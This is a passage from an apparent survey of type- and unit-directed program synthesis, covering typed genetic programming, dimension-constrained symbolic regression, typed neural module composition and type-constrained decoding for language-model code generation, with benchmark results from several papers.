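Some recent synthesizers get their probabilities from a language model instead of training a network for one domain. *Guided Tensor Lifting* (2025) asks a language model for complete solutions, builds a probabilistic grammar of program templates around them, and searches that grammar. *Narcissus* (2026) similarly uses a language model's proposals to guide a search from input-output examples. Wrong guesses can still be useful in both systems, because they only need to lead the search to the right part of the space.

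*Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) uses DeepSynth to infer hidden rules about visual scenes from labelled examples. DeepSynth searches a language that contains the same basic properties and relations used to generate the scenes, so the correct rule is likely to be in the search space. It can search with equal rule probabilities or with learned ones.

*Stochastic Summaries* (2026) describes a learner that searches for a short random program that could have generated a dataset, and uses types to make sure its starting programs do not exclude the data. Suppose the data are expressions, each either a variable named X, Y or Z or the sum of two smaller expressions. The type determines the outline of the first program, which chooses at random between a variable and a sum. It then chooses a name for the variable or calls itself twice to build the sum. Each random choice has its own adjustable probability.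 If the function takes an expression as input, the outline handles variables and sums separately, much as Myth splits on a list, and passes only the smaller parts to recursive calls. Because every choice is random, the outline gives a non-zero probability to every expression built from the kinds of parts seen in the data.

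## Typed search for equations and neural networks

Types can also restrict a search for strategies, physical formulas or neural networks. How much they reduce the number of examples needed depends on the kind of object. An ill-typed list program often crashes, so it would fail the examples anyway, but a formula that adds metres to seconds still produces a number and may fit the data.

### Evolving well-typed programs

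Genetic programming imitates natural selection. It starts with a population of random programs, scores each one on the task, and makes new programs from the better ones. Crossover swaps parts of two programs, and mutation replaces part of a program with a new random part. In the original method, every function had to accept any value that another function could return, a property known as closure, so in the small list language a designer would have to invent a result for tail(3).

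David Montana's strongly typed genetic programming (1995) removes this requirement. The user assigns a type to each variable, constant, function argument and function result. All three ways of making programs then produce only programs that match those types.

When creating a program, the generator picks only functions whose result has the type it needs. It also checks a precomputed table of the types that programs of each depth can produce. Suppose the input is an integer n and the library can wrap an integer in a list. The shallowest list, wrap(n), takes two levels, so the generator does not choose length, which takes a list, when only one level remains below it.

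In typed crossover, two programs may exchange only parts of the same type. For example, the parents succ(length(tail(x))) and sum(reverse(x)) have four and three parts, counting each whole program as a part, so there are 12 possible swaps. The types match in six of them. One of these exchanges tail(x) and reverse(x), giving succ(length(reverse(x))) and sum(tail(x)). In the other six, neither offspring fits the signature list → integer, because each is either ill-typed or returns a list.

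**Mutation.** The new random part must have the same type as the part it replaces.

Montana also allowed polymorphic functions. The generator fixes the types of such a function when it places the function in a new program, and the program's descendants inherit those types.

*Strongly typed genetic programming in evolving cooperation strategies* (Haynes, Wainwright and colleagues, 1995) compared typed and untyped evolution on a pursuit task, in which several predators must capture a prey on a grid. The typed version evolved significantly better strategies, which were also easier to understand. The predators succeeded without sensing each other's positions or communicating, and the evolved programs were competitive with hand-designed ones.

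This gain in the performance of the evolved programs probably came from a more efficient search, since types left fewer programs to explore and the task had no input-output pairs that the researchers could have cut.

Later work made the types more flexible. Haynes, Schoenefeld and Wainwright added a type hierarchy in *Type Inheritance in Strongly Typed Genetic Programming*. The hierarchy can express, for example, that every integer is also a number. Spector and co-workers (2022) used a type system derived from Milner's to evolve programs with polymorphic functions, including functions from existing codebases.

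### Physical units as types

Symbolic regression is the search for a formula that fits numerical data. In physics, each variable has a unit, which works as a type. *Bayesian Symbolic Regression with Entropic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents a unit as a list of seven exponents, one for each base unit. Velocity, in metres per second, has the exponent 1 for metres, −1 for seconds and 0 for the other five.

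Multiplying two quantities adds their exponents, and dividing them subtracts the divisor's. Two quantities can be added only if all their exponents match. Functions such as cosine and logarithm accept only dimensionless numbers, whose exponents are all 0.

A library from Tenachi, Ibata and Diakogiannis (2023), in *Deep symbolic regression for physics guided by units constraints*, is small enough to count by hand. It contains +, /, cos, a velocity v, a length x and a time t, and the output should be a velocity. Let N(n) be the number of formulas with n symbols when units don't matter. There are three formulas with one symbol. A longer formula either applies cos to a formula with one symbol fewer or joins two shorter formulas with + or /, so

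N(n) = N(n − 1) + 2·Σ N(i)·N(n − 1 − i), with i running from 1 to n − 2.

| Symbols | All formulas | Consistent units | Units of velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 21 | 12 | 2 |
| 4 | 57 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 327 | 85 | 11 |
| Total | 411 | 103 | 14 |

The two three-symbol formulas with units of velocity are v + v and x/t. In total, the unit constraints leave 14 of the 411 formulas, or about 3%. Tenachi and colleagues report a reduction from 268 to 6 for the same library and length limit, presumably because they leave out some redundant formulas.

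These units can reduce the number of examples needed, which the signature list → integer did not do in the small list language. Suppose the true law is v + x/t, and one measurement has v = 3, x = 8, t = 4 and output 5. Eight of the 411 formulas fit. Two are v + x/t and x/t + v, and the other six compute t + 1, for example as t + x/x. These six break the rules for units but run without an error, so a learner that ignores units needs another measurement to exclude them. With units, only the two correct formulas remain.

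The saving would disappear quickly if the data were exact and plentiful, because a second measurement would usually rule out t + 1. Noise makes wrong formulas harder to rule out. In the same example, t + cos(cos(x)) equals 4.989, so it would also fit if the measurement could be off by 0.3%.

### Enforcing units while a formula is being written

PhySO, the system that Tenachi and colleagues built, checks units before it chooses each symbol. A neural network writes the formula with each operator before its arguments. After +, v, / and x, the unfinished formula is v + x/□. The search then continues as follows:

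1. PhySO works out which units □ needs. The sum must be a velocity, so x/□ must also be a velocity and □ must be a time.
2. It sets the probability of every symbol that cannot lead to a time to zero. This excludes x, v and cos, but leaves t, and also + and /, since t + t and x/v are times.
3. The network's probabilities decide among the remaining symbols.

Sometimes the required units are still undetermined, as with the first factor of a product, which can have any units because the second factor can make up the difference. PhySO then does not restrict the choice by units until more of the expression is fixed.

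The network also receives the required units and the units of the neighbouring symbols as input. In each round, it generates 10,000 formulas. PhySO fits their numerical constants to the data, then trains the network to make the best 5% more likely. PhySO trains a new network for each problem.

A formula can still reach a dead end if its units require more symbols than the length limit allows. PhySO then discards it. This happens to most formulas in the first rounds, before the network has learned to follow the rules about units. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) describes a way to detect dead ends earlier. Every rule about units is a linear equation in the exponents, so the program can solve the equations for the whole formula at once, before fitting constants.

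Tenachi and colleagues tested which parts of PhySO mattered by switching them off. They used six formulas from physics, with 1,000 noiseless data points for each, and ran each version five times. Every version got the same number of attempts at a given formula, from 100,000 for the easiest to 10 million for the hardest. The last column of the table covers one of the six formulas, which gives the density of dark matter around a galaxy.

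| How the system chooses symbols | How it uses units | Exact formula found, average | Dark matter formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | To block symbols and as input | 100% | 100% |
| Network | To block symbols | 63% | 40% |
| Network | As input | 47% | 100% |
| Network | Not at all | 37% | 100% |
| At random | To block symbols | 37% | 20% |
| At random | Not at all | 23% | 100% |

Blocking symbols helped on average, with or without a network, but it made the dark matter formula harder to find. Tenachi and colleagues explain that the inverse of any suitable cubic polynomial solves this case, so an unrestricted search can succeed in many ways, while strict units slow the search down. Only the full system found the formula for a damped oscillation, which contains both an exponential and a cosine.

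The ablation measures how much search is needed. Few wrong formulas can fit 1,000 exact points, so a version that failed had most likely run out of attempts. The experiment did not vary the number of data points, so it does not show that units reduce the number of examples needed.

### Behaviour under noise

The larger test used the Feynman benchmark, a set of 120 equations mostly from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. Each system received 10,000 data points per equation and had to recover the exact formula. Tenachi and colleagues left out four equations and let PhySO try up to a million candidate formulas per run.

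On noiseless data, PhySO recovered 58.5% of the equations. DSR, a similar system without units, recovered about 42%, but it made half as many attempts, and its score includes a few problems from another benchmark. uDSR, which combines five search techniques, did better than PhySO.

The ranking changed when the researchers added noise. At a noise level of 10%, PhySO still recovered more than 53% of the equations, compared with 10.7% for uDSR and 0.7% for AI Feynman 2.0, which had been almost level with PhySO on exact data. Units probably contributed, since they exclude wrong formulas that noisy data cannot. But the comparison does not isolate their effect, because both rivals simplify a problem by looking for symmetries and separable parts in the data, a technique that Tenachi and colleagues say is extremely sensitive to noise. The ablation does not isolate the effect of units under noise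 either, since they ran it only on noiseless data.

Units helped little when PhySO searched observations of exploding stars for the law of the universe's expansion. The only variable in the formula was a dimensionless measure of how far the expansion has stretched the light, so PhySO could put it inside a square root, a logarithm or a power without breaking any rule. In the ablation on artificial data, every version with a network recovered this law in all five runs, whether or not it used units. On the real data, PhySO came across the standard cosmological formula during the search but ended with simpler formulas that fitted better, all with consistent units. Tenachi and colleagues do not take the better fit as evidence against the standard theory, because the dataset contains too many nearby stars and leaves out other kinds of observation.

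Some systems make all variables dimensionless before they search, for example by replacing two lengths with their ratio. This reduces the number of variables and guarantees a physically valid formula, but it discards information about the original units. In a formula for gravity, the search may subtract a ratio of lengths from a ratio of masses because both are plain numbers, although subtracting a length from a mass would be invalid.

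*Symmetry-Constrained Language-Guided Program Synthesis for Discovering Governing Equations* (2026) reports that its system's constraints pruned 71.3% of the candidates, mostly through unit checks at each step of a grammar. If that share applies to the whole space, the search becomes about 3.5 times smaller, much less than the 29-fold reduction in the hand count. The difference may be partly because the system rescales its variables to be dimensionless. *DISCOVER* (2026) also tracks units throughout its search to exclude invalid formulas early.

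### Constants with unknown units

Many physical laws contain constants, and a scientist looking for a new law may not know their units. If the search can add constants with any units, the unit constraint no longer rules out any sum. For example, adding a length x to a time t is invalid, but x + c·t is valid if c is a velocity.

A formula's units are easy to balance if its constants can be assigned units. *Physics-Informed Symbolic Regression for Predicting the Glass Transition Temperature* (2026) describes a search that ignored units. The researchers then revised the resulting formulas by hand, reinterpreting plain numbers as known physical quantities so that the units balanced. In this work, units helped with interpretation but did not narrow the search.

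PhySO normally needs the user to state the units of each constant. For cases where the user can't, Tenachi and colleagues suggest supplying one adjustable constant for each variable, with the same units as that variable, and one with the units of the output. PhySO can then combine them. Given data on gases, it combined constants for pressure, volume, amount and temperature into a single constant C and found

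P = C·nT/V

where P is pressure, n amount, T temperature and V volume. C has the units of the gas constant, which PhySO had in effect rediscovered. It also recovered the law of gravity, with a constant corresponding to Newton's G.

With these extra constants, the search can still write a sum that units would otherwise rule out, but the formula is longer. To add x and t, it has to write x + t·(a/b), where a is a length and b a time. This takes four more symbols than x + t. In a learner that favors short formulas, units then act as a prior rather than a strict filter. Tenachi and colleagues acknowledge that the extra constants enlarge the search space and usually make problems harder. They report that PhySO solved five such problems but do not say how often it succeeded on each.

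*InsightSR* (2026) handles variables whose units are missing from the dataset. It uses a language model to infer probable units from the problem description and then enforces them for the rest of the search, so a wrong guess could exclude the correct formula.

### Composing neural networks by type

Testing a candidate takes much longer when it is a neural network, because it has to be trained first. *HOUDINI* describes a system that searches for ways to connect neural modules and then trains each combination by gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside the modules step by step to reduce the error. Reducing the number of candidates therefore saves much more time than in a search for list programs.

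Each module has a type that specifies its inputs and outputs. The basic data are tensors, which are arrays of numbers with fixed dimensions, so a 28 × 28 pixel image and a 32 × 32 pixel image have different types. A tensor's type also depends on whether its numbers are real values or truth values. Lists and graphs of tensors have their own types.

Suppose the task is to count the images in a list that show the digit 7. HOUDINI might build the program

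count ∘ map(classify ∘ features)

where ∘ means that the output of the module on the right goes into the one on the left. The module features turns one image into a set of numbers, and classify turns those numbers into a score. The operation map applies both to every image in the list, and count turns the list of scores into a number. Without map, the program would be ill-typed, because features accepts one image and not a list. Types also help to design new modules. HOUDINI uses the input and output types to decide which kind of network to create, such as one suited to images or one suited to sequences.

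The table gives the number of candidates with and without types for two tasks in one sequence. Size is the number of modules and operations in the program. The untyped search checked only that each function had the right number of arguments.

| Size | First task, untyped | First task, typed | Fourth task, untyped | Fourth task, typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8,182 | 2 | 24,182 | 9 |
| 5 | 110,372 | 20 | 422,619 | 51 |
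| 6 | 1,318,972 | 44 | 6,474,938 | 175 |

At size 6, types reduce the number of candidates by a factor of about 30,000 for the first task and 37,000 for the fourth. If training took one minute per candidate, the typed search for the fourth task would take three hours and the untyped one twelve years.

These figures measure only the amount of search. The researchers counted the untyped candidates but did not train them. Most would probably have failed immediately because a module received data of the wrong shape. The others would have run despite confusing real values with truth values.

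### Reusing modules on later tasks

After each task, HOUDINI freezes the trained modules and adds them to its library. A later search can reuse a trained module or create a new one in its place, so learning a new task never worsens performance on earlier ones. The fourth task in the table has more candidates than the first because the library has grown by then.

In one sequence of tasks, HOUDINI learned to recognize a digit, count that digit in a list, count toys in photographs, and recognize a toy. For the third task, it reused the counting module from the second and trained new modules to process the photographs. Although HOUDINI had trained these modules only on counts, they could recognize a toy on their own with an error of 6%, close to the 5% for modules newly trained for recognition.

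The researchers also varied the amount of data, giving each method between 2% and 100% of the training examples on the counting tasks. When HOUDINI could reuse something from earlier tasks, its error was much lower than that of networks trained from scratch and of two standard methods for transferring knowledge between networks, even with little data. The training lists contained two to five images and the test lists six to eight, so the improvement also held on longer inputs.

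This is evidence that reuse reduces the number of examples needed, but not that types do. The comparison networks lacked HOUDINI's growing library and its search for new ways to connect modules. An untyped search with the same library could in principle find the same programs, given enough time to train millions of candidates. Types made reuse practical by reducing the number of candidates to train, and reuse lowered the error.

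Reusing learned modules did not always help. On a task that involved finding the routes with the lowest total weight through a grid of traffic-sign images, HOUDINI had an average error of 3.31 when it reused a route-finding module learned on a grid of handwritten digits. A simpler method that reused only an image-reading module had an error of 2.08.

HOUDINI's main search fills typed holes and tries simple programs first, as λ² does. The paper also tests an evolutionary search that uses types to restrict crossover and mutation, as Montana's method does. Even with these restrictions, its results varied greatly from run to run, and it often timed out. In one sequence of nine tasks, it found no program for six.

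DreamCoder, introduced two years later, kept the typed search and the growing library but dropped the trainable modules, so it can test a candidate by running it on the examples without training it first.

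## Types in code generation by language models

HOUDINI and DreamCoder search a library in which every operation has a type. A language model instead writes a program as text, one token (a short piece of text, such as a word or a bracket) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it samples one. This procedure does not stop the program from passing a number to a function that takes a string.

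Type errors used to be common in code written by language models. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) examined programs that six models had written in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. On average, 94% of the errors that stopped programs from compiling were type errors and 6% were syntax errors.

### Blocking tokens that lead to type errors

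Mündler and colleagues propose type-constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would make it impossible to complete a well-typed program. In one of their examples, the model must check whether a string represents a whole number. It has converted the string to a number, `num`, and has just written `parseInt(num`. The function `parseInt` takes a string, so the argument does not yet have the right type.

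| Possible continuation | Problem | Syntax check | Type check |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | Ends the line inside an open bracket | Blocks | Blocks |
| `ber` | Turns num into number, a name the program never declared | Allows | Blocks |
| `()` | Calls a number as if it were a function | Allows | Blocks |
| `, 10)` | Passes a number where parseInt needs a string | Allows | Blocks |
| `.toString()` | None | Allows | Allows |

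The model CodeLlama 34B wrote `, 10)` when it was free to choose, and the program did not compile. With the constraint, decoding works like this:

1. The model proposes a token, drawn according to its probabilities.
2. An automaton reads the token character by character. Its state records the structure of the program so far, the variables in scope with their types, and the type that the current expression must have. Here the expression is num, a number, and it must become a string.
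3. A search looks for a sequence of operations that turns the type the expression has into the type it needs. From a number, `.toString` leads to a function that takes no arguments and returns a string, and calling that function gives the string.
4. If the search finds a route, the decoder keeps the token. Otherwise it sets the token's probability to zero, scales up the others and draws again.

An ordinary type checker can't guide the decoder because it checks finished programs, while the decoder has to solve a type inhabitation problem for a partly written expression. Even a name may be incomplete. If x is a number and xy is a string, an expression that so far reads "x" could still have either type.

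The search never returns a route that does not exist, so any partial program the decoder allows can be completed into a well-typed one. But there are infinitely many types to explore, since functions can return functions, and the search has to skip complicated ones to terminate. It can therefore block a well-typed program. The decoder also covers only part of TypeScript, with about 11,000 lines of code compared with more than 427,000 in the official compiler.

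The extra computation is moderate, because the first token the model proposes is nearly always acceptable. For the smallest model, it was acceptable 99.4% of the time on one benchmark. Averaged over the models, the median time per program rose by 39% on one benchmark and 52% on the other.

### Fewer errors, slightly more correct programs

Mündler and colleagues used six models with 2 to 34 billion parameters: three sizes of Gemma 2, DeepSeek Coder 33B, CodeLlama 34B and Qwen2.5 32B. The tasks came from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming problems with tests for the finished code. The models wrote functions from descriptions, translated functions from Python, and repaired programs that did not compile.

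When the models wrote new functions, the constraint removed 75% of the compilation errors on HumanEval and 56% on MBPP. Eliminating every syntax error would have removed only 9% and 5%. For writing and translation, the number of correct programs rose much less, with an average relative gain between 3.5% and 5.5% depending on the task and benchmark. Gemma 2 27B, for instance, went from 69.5% to 71.2% correct on HumanEval. The gain for repair averaged 37%, partly because every repair task starts from a program that fails to compile.

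Many of the programs that compiled only with the type constraint were still wrong, especially those from weak models. Across the two benchmarks, the constraint let 99 more of Gemma 2 2B's new functions compile, but judging by its scores, only about 15 of them passed the tests. For Qwen2.5 32B, 21 more compiled and 15 of those passed. A stronger model's program seems more likely to be correct apart from a single mistake, which a type check can correct.

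Because their decoder did not cover all of TypeScript, Mündler and colleagues first had each model generate programs without the type constraint. They kept the programs that compiled and regenerated the rest with the constraint. A program that does not compile already counts as incorrect, so the constraint could raise a model's score but not lower it. The regenerated programs were also second attempts, and the main comparison does not show how many of the failures a second unconstrained attempt would have fixed.

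### Constraining every program

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, used the same decoder and the same six models but applied the constraint to every program from the start. They ran each setting ten times, at three temperatures, which control how randomly a model chooses tokens. At the lowest temperature, 0.1, the models scored as follows on HumanEval.

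| Model | Correct without constraint | Correct with constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.7% | 32.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.4% | 50.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 67.6% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 50.3% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 74.8% | 68.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.3% | 72.3% |

Unconstrained generation produced correct programs more often than constrained generation in all 24 tested combinations of model, benchmark and temperature, and the difference was statistically significant in 22. The constraint did not reliably increase the share of programs that compile. In one setting, it raised the share from 92.6% to 94.9% for CodeLlama but lowered it from 98.1% to 90.9% for Qwen2.5. Some constrained runs reached the limit of 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens before finishing the program, which almost never happened without the constraint.

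The main cause was that the decoder rejected valid programs. Biagiola and colleagues collected 4,231 programs that Gemma 2 2B had written without constraints for HumanEval and that the TypeScript compiler accepted. The decoder's type checker rejected 982 of them, or 23%. Among other things, it does not support types defined in the program itself or calls to functions defined further down in the file.

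One of the rejected programs counts the even and odd palindromes up to n. The model wrote a loop that calls isPalindrome and defined that function below the loop, which TypeScript permits. Under the constraint, the decoder accepts the letters "is" because they could begin the name of an existing function. It then blocks "Palindrome" because isPalindrome has not been defined yet. The model instead completes the name as isNaN, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number, and later defines a helper called isN that the program never calls. The resulting program is well-typed but incorrect. In other runs, the same block caused the model to repeat itself until it reached the limit.

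The damage occurs because the decoder checks programs token by token. Suppose a model calls a helper defined further down in 80% of its programs, which the checker rejects, and writes the test directly in the loop in the other 20%. If the decoder checked only finished programs and discarded the rejected ones, it would need five attempts on average to get a program it could keep, but every program it kept would contain the direct test. When the decoder checks each token instead, the model writes "is", the start of the helper's name, in 80% of runs, and the decoder accepts it. By the time the decoder blocks the rest of the name, the model can no longer write the direct test there.

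Biagiola and colleagues also measured the probability that each model assigned to the finished programs it generated. At temperature 0.1, the constrained programs were significantly less probable on 22% of tasks and more probable on 2%. For Gemma 2 2B on HumanEval, the difference disappeared on tasks the model solved both with and without the constraint. This supports their explanation that the decoder does harm when it pushes a model away from the code it would normally generate.

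The two papers' results are compatible. A constraint that covers only part of a language can fix programs that have already failed, but it can also break programs that would have compiled without it. When a full compiler is available, it is safer to generate code without the constraint first and apply the constraint only after a failure.

### Fitting the model to the checker, or the checker to the language

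Biagiola and colleagues use "alignment" to mean the overlap between three sets of programs: those a model is likely to write, those that are valid in the target language, and those the checker allows. They calculate it by dividing the number of programs in all three sets by the number in at least one. This is unrelated to the usual meaning of AI alignment, which concerns a system's goals. Changing either the model or the checker can improve alignment in their sense.

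Fine-tuning gave Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 32B a reward of 1 for each program the decoder's checker accepted and 0 for every other program.

| Model and benchmark | Constrained, before → after | Unconstrained, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, HumanEval | 32.0% → 32.1% | 35.7% → 32.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | 44.9% → 46.6% | 50.4% → 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, HumanEval | 72.3% → 77.6% | 82.3% → 82.0% |
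| Qwen2.5 32B, MBPP | 70.1% → 76.3% | 79.5% → 80.1% |

Fine-tuning recovered about half of what Qwen2.5 had lost. Gemma closed the gap on HumanEval only because its unconstrained score fell. The reward does not depend on whether a program does what the task requires, so a model can receive it for well-typed but incorrect code. The training tasks also came from the two test benchmarks, so gains on unfamiliar tasks may be smaller.

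To study the checker, Biagiola and colleagues switched to TOML, a simple configuration file format. A checker can cover all of TOML's syntax, which is impractical for TypeScript's types. They then removed features one at a time, and a model could still express the required data after each removal. The table gives the share of 100 tasks in which the output exactly matched the reference, averaged over ten runs.

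| Checker | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
| Complete syntax | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| Comments forbidden | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| All optional spaces forbidden | 33.9% | 29.2% | 15.7% |
| Space before "=" forbidden | 28.6% | 39.7% | 1.9% |

The complete checker helped the weakest model most. The strongest model gained nothing because, apart from runs that timed out, it made syntax mistakes in only 0.2% of cases. It was also harmed most when the checker disallowed the space it normally puts before an equals sign.

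An enumerative search like DeepSynth's can delete programs that reverse a list twice in a row, because it will still reach their shorter equivalents. A language model, however, assigns probabilities to particular text, so if a checker deletes the usual way of writing a program, an equivalent one may be so improbable that the model never produces it. The TOML experiment involves only syntax, so it doesn't show how much a complete type checker would help.

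Building a type-constrained decoder is hard because its checker must handle every unfinished program. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides a general framework for writing such constraints, but its type-safe decoder covers only a subset of TypeScript. *Generative Compilation* (2026) instead turns a partial program into a complete one and gives it to the ordinary compiler, which avoids writing a second version of the language's type rules.

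### Choosing typing rules instead of tokens

A decoder that blocks bad tokens does not improve the model's choice among the remaining ones. *TyFlow* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Java function that should return the first odd number in a list. CodeT5, a small model, used an undeclared variable. With type constraints, it wrote a well-typed function that was still wrong.

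TyFlow has the model choose typing rules instead of writing text. As in the reading of programs as proofs, each rule fixes part of the program and leaves smaller goals, much like the typed holes in Myth. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a program that applies the identity function to the value true:

1. The goal is a program p of any type t. The model chooses the rule for applying a function, so p becomes p₁(p₂). The new goals are a function p₁ from some type t₁ to t, and an argument p₂ of type t₁.
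2. For p₁, the model chooses the rule for defining a function. This leaves a goal for the body, with a new variable in scope.
3. For the body, the model chooses the rule for using a variable. It also supplies the variable's name, x, and its type, truth value. TyFlow checks that x is in scope with that type. By unification, t₁ must now be the type of truth values as well.
4. The argument p₂ therefore has to be a truth value, and the model supplies true.

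TyFlow gives the model the current goal at every step, so the model does not have to infer from earlier code which variables are available or what type the next part needs. For training, TyFlow uses a type checker to convert existing programs into sequences of such choices. Huang and colleagues prove that every well-typed program has such a sequence, so TyFlow, unlike Mündler and colleagues' decoder, does not exclude valid programs. The guarantee covers only the type system implemented in TyFlow. For Java, the researchers implemented a subset of the language and tested only tasks that fit it.

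Two small models were fine-tuned with and without TyFlow. One of the two test languages was SuFu, a functional language with an unusual type system and few existing programs to learn from.

| Language | Model | First program correct, without → with TyFlow | Programs that fail to compile, without → with TyFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuFu | CodeT5, 220 million parameters | 24% → 38% | 83% → 0% |
| SuFu | T5Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 29% → 43% | 61% → 0% |
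| Java | CodeT5, 220 million parameters | 10% → 12% | 39% → 4% |
| Java | T5Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 18% → 23% | 15% → 3% |

The test sets were small. SuFu had 58 tasks, and CodeT5 went from 14 correct programs to 22. On Java, it improved by about one task. The TyFlow models also received an extra round of training to adapt them to the new format.

In Huang and colleagues' ablation on SuFu, most of the improvement came from rejecting ill-typed choices, which only partly supports their view that the gains come from the model's better grasp of the type system. When CodeT5 produced sequences of typing rules without any checks, it solved 24% of the tasks, the same as when it wrote ordinary text, and 74% of its programs failed to compile. Adding checks on the form of each sequence raised the score to 28%, and adding type checks raised it to 38%. Showing the model the current goal left the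 score at 38% but raised the share of tasks with a correct program among the first ten from 43% to 47%.

The new format still made those rejections more useful. When the researchers let CodeT5 write ordinary SuFu code and discarded programs that did not compile, it solved 31% of the tasks. They treat filtering out such programs as equivalent to constrained decoding, but the isPalindrome case shows that the two can differ. They did not test a token-by-token constraint on SuFu.

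### Signatures and examples in the prompt

Each prompt in the TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP describes the task in words, gives the function's signature and adds a few input-output examples. A model can often write the function from the description alone, so these benchmarks test learning from examples only indirectly. The signature is in the prompt whether or not the decoder enforces types, so the experiments measure the effect of enforcement and not the value of the information in the signature. Neither study varied the number of examples.

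*DatalogBench* (2026) comes closer to separating these sources of information. In this benchmark, models write programs in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases, from a request in ordinary language. The prompt presents the available data through either signatures or descriptions. Without examples, six models averaged 52.9% with signatures and 54.9% with descriptions. Adding a single input-output example raised the average by 6.9 points with signatures and 5.7 with descriptions. Averaged over all conditions, scores were only 1.4 points higher with descriptions than with signatures, a difference that could be due to chance. About a fifth of the programs written without examples compiled but computed the wrong result, and one example can expose some of those errors. Every prompt included either signatures or descriptions, so the benchmark does not show how much signatures help compared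 with having neither.

A prompt can also contain everything that a typed synthesizer would receive. For recursive functions, *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (2026) includes type signatures, data type definitions, a grammar and input-output examples in the prompt. A typed synthesizer such as Myth would use the types to decide which expressions to build. In a language model, the types affect the probabilities of the output, as the rest of the prompt does, but the model can still write an ill-typed program.

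### Inducing programs with a learned prior

Earlier synthesizers used hand-designed languages to keep the number of candidate programs manageable. *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (2025) describes a shift to language models that write in general-purpose languages such as Python. The number of possible programs in these languages is enormous, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training to narrow them down.

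Language models can write programs even when examples are the only specification. In *PBE Meets LLM*, Zhang (2025) gave models example tables, asked them to write functions that turn one table into another, and ran the functions on new inputs. The models were more accurate than conventional example-based systems and handled more input formats. Zhang also proposes a hybrid that tries a conventional synthesizer first and calls a language model only if that fails.

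*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learns the rules of unfamiliar games by writing programs. Each program takes its own record of the situation, the latest observation and an action, and returns a predicted observation and an updated record. The software replays every past move through the program and reports any wrong predictions, and the language model uses these reports to revise the program. With this method, one model's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 58.7% to 99.2%.

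One of their other games shows what the examples and the prior each contribute. The agent has to discover which strings of the letters a, b, c and d satisfy a hidden rule. It may ask about strings of its choice before taking a quiz. On one level, it asked about twelve strings:

| Rule in the program at the time | Strings the agent asked about | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | a: yes | The rule may involve a |
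| Ends in a | b, c, d, ab, ba: no | ba ends in a, so the rule is wrong |
| Starts and ends in a | aa, aba, ac: yes | ac does not end in a, so the rule is wrong |
| Contains more a's than b's | baa, cad: yes; abba: no | All three answers fit |

The agent then classified all eight quiz strings correctly. Every rule it tried had the signature string → truth value, so the signature did not help it choose between them. The twelve yes-or-no answers weren't enough on their own either, because they can distinguish at most 2^12 = 4,096 rules, and far more short programs map strings to truth values. The agent found the right rule because it tried simple, plausible rules early. The language model, which had also played the game's earlier levels, determined that order.

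Zeng and colleagues do not describe a type-directed search. The model writes programs, and a replay check removes those that do not fit. On the ten hardest ARC-AGI-3 games, removing the replay check lowered a weaker model's score from 72.9% to 62.3%, and replacing the program with prose notes lowered it to 58.8%. They did not test a version with type constraints.

In such a system, a type check would mostly repeat work that the replay already does. A program that crashes or returns the wrong kind of data makes a wrong prediction, so the replay rejects it, just as the first example in the small list language removed every program that the signature excluded. Early rejection was valuable to λ² and Metagol because they tried many candidates, but it saves much less search when a language model proposes a good program within a few attempts.

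Types could still add information when a wrong program runs and fits the examples, as max(price, month) did. A language model's prior may already make some of these programs unlikely, since people rarely write code that compares a price with a month, but only if the variable names or the task description show what the numbers mean. The studies above do not compare typed and untyped induction by a language model with different numbers of examples, so how often a type would make an example unnecessary is an open question.

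There is more direct evidence for other ways to reduce the number of examples needed. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) uses a language model to assign prior probabilities to Python programs, updates the probabilities after each example, and chooses the next input to ask about so that the answer is informative. On the CodeARC benchmark, this method was up to 22 percentage points more accurate than an agent that relied on the language model alone, and needed up to 10.5 fewer examples.

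## Where the signature comes from, and what a poor one costs

Most of the comparisons above assume a signature that allows the target program. In practice, a user may write the wrong signature or none at all, and then the synthesizer has to infer one from the examples or other data.

A signature is too narrow if it excludes the target program, and too wide if it admits many programs besides the target. A more general type usually makes a narrower signature, since fewer programs have the type `list of a → list of a` than `list of integers → list of integers`.

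### One example pair, several signatures

Suppose a user wants to remove adjacent duplicates, so that [1, 1, 2, 2, 1] becomes [1, 2, 1], and supplies the pair [1, 1, 1] → [1]. The pair has only one type in a language without polymorphism, but James, Guo and colleagues (2020) point out in *Digging for Fold* that it is consistent with several in Haskell. The table lists the five types they mention and adds, in the second row, the one the user needs.

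| Signature | A program of this type that fits the pair | Allows the target? |
|---|---|---|
| list of integers → list of integers | Keep only the smallest element | Yes |
| list of a → list of a, for any a with an equality test | Remove all duplicates | Yes |
| list of a → list of a | Keep only the first element | No |
| list of a → list of integers | Return the length minus 2, in a list | No |
| list of integers → list of a | None, since the output is always empty | No |
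| a → b | None | No |

With the signature list of a → list of a, the search can't find the target, but it may well return the program that keeps the first element. A second pair, [1, 2, 3] → [1, 2, 3], would expose the mistake, because no function of this type fits both pairs. The solver-based check by Mulleners and colleagues can detect this conflict before any search. They note that people usually treat types and examples as ground truth, which is unsafe when a tool has generated them.

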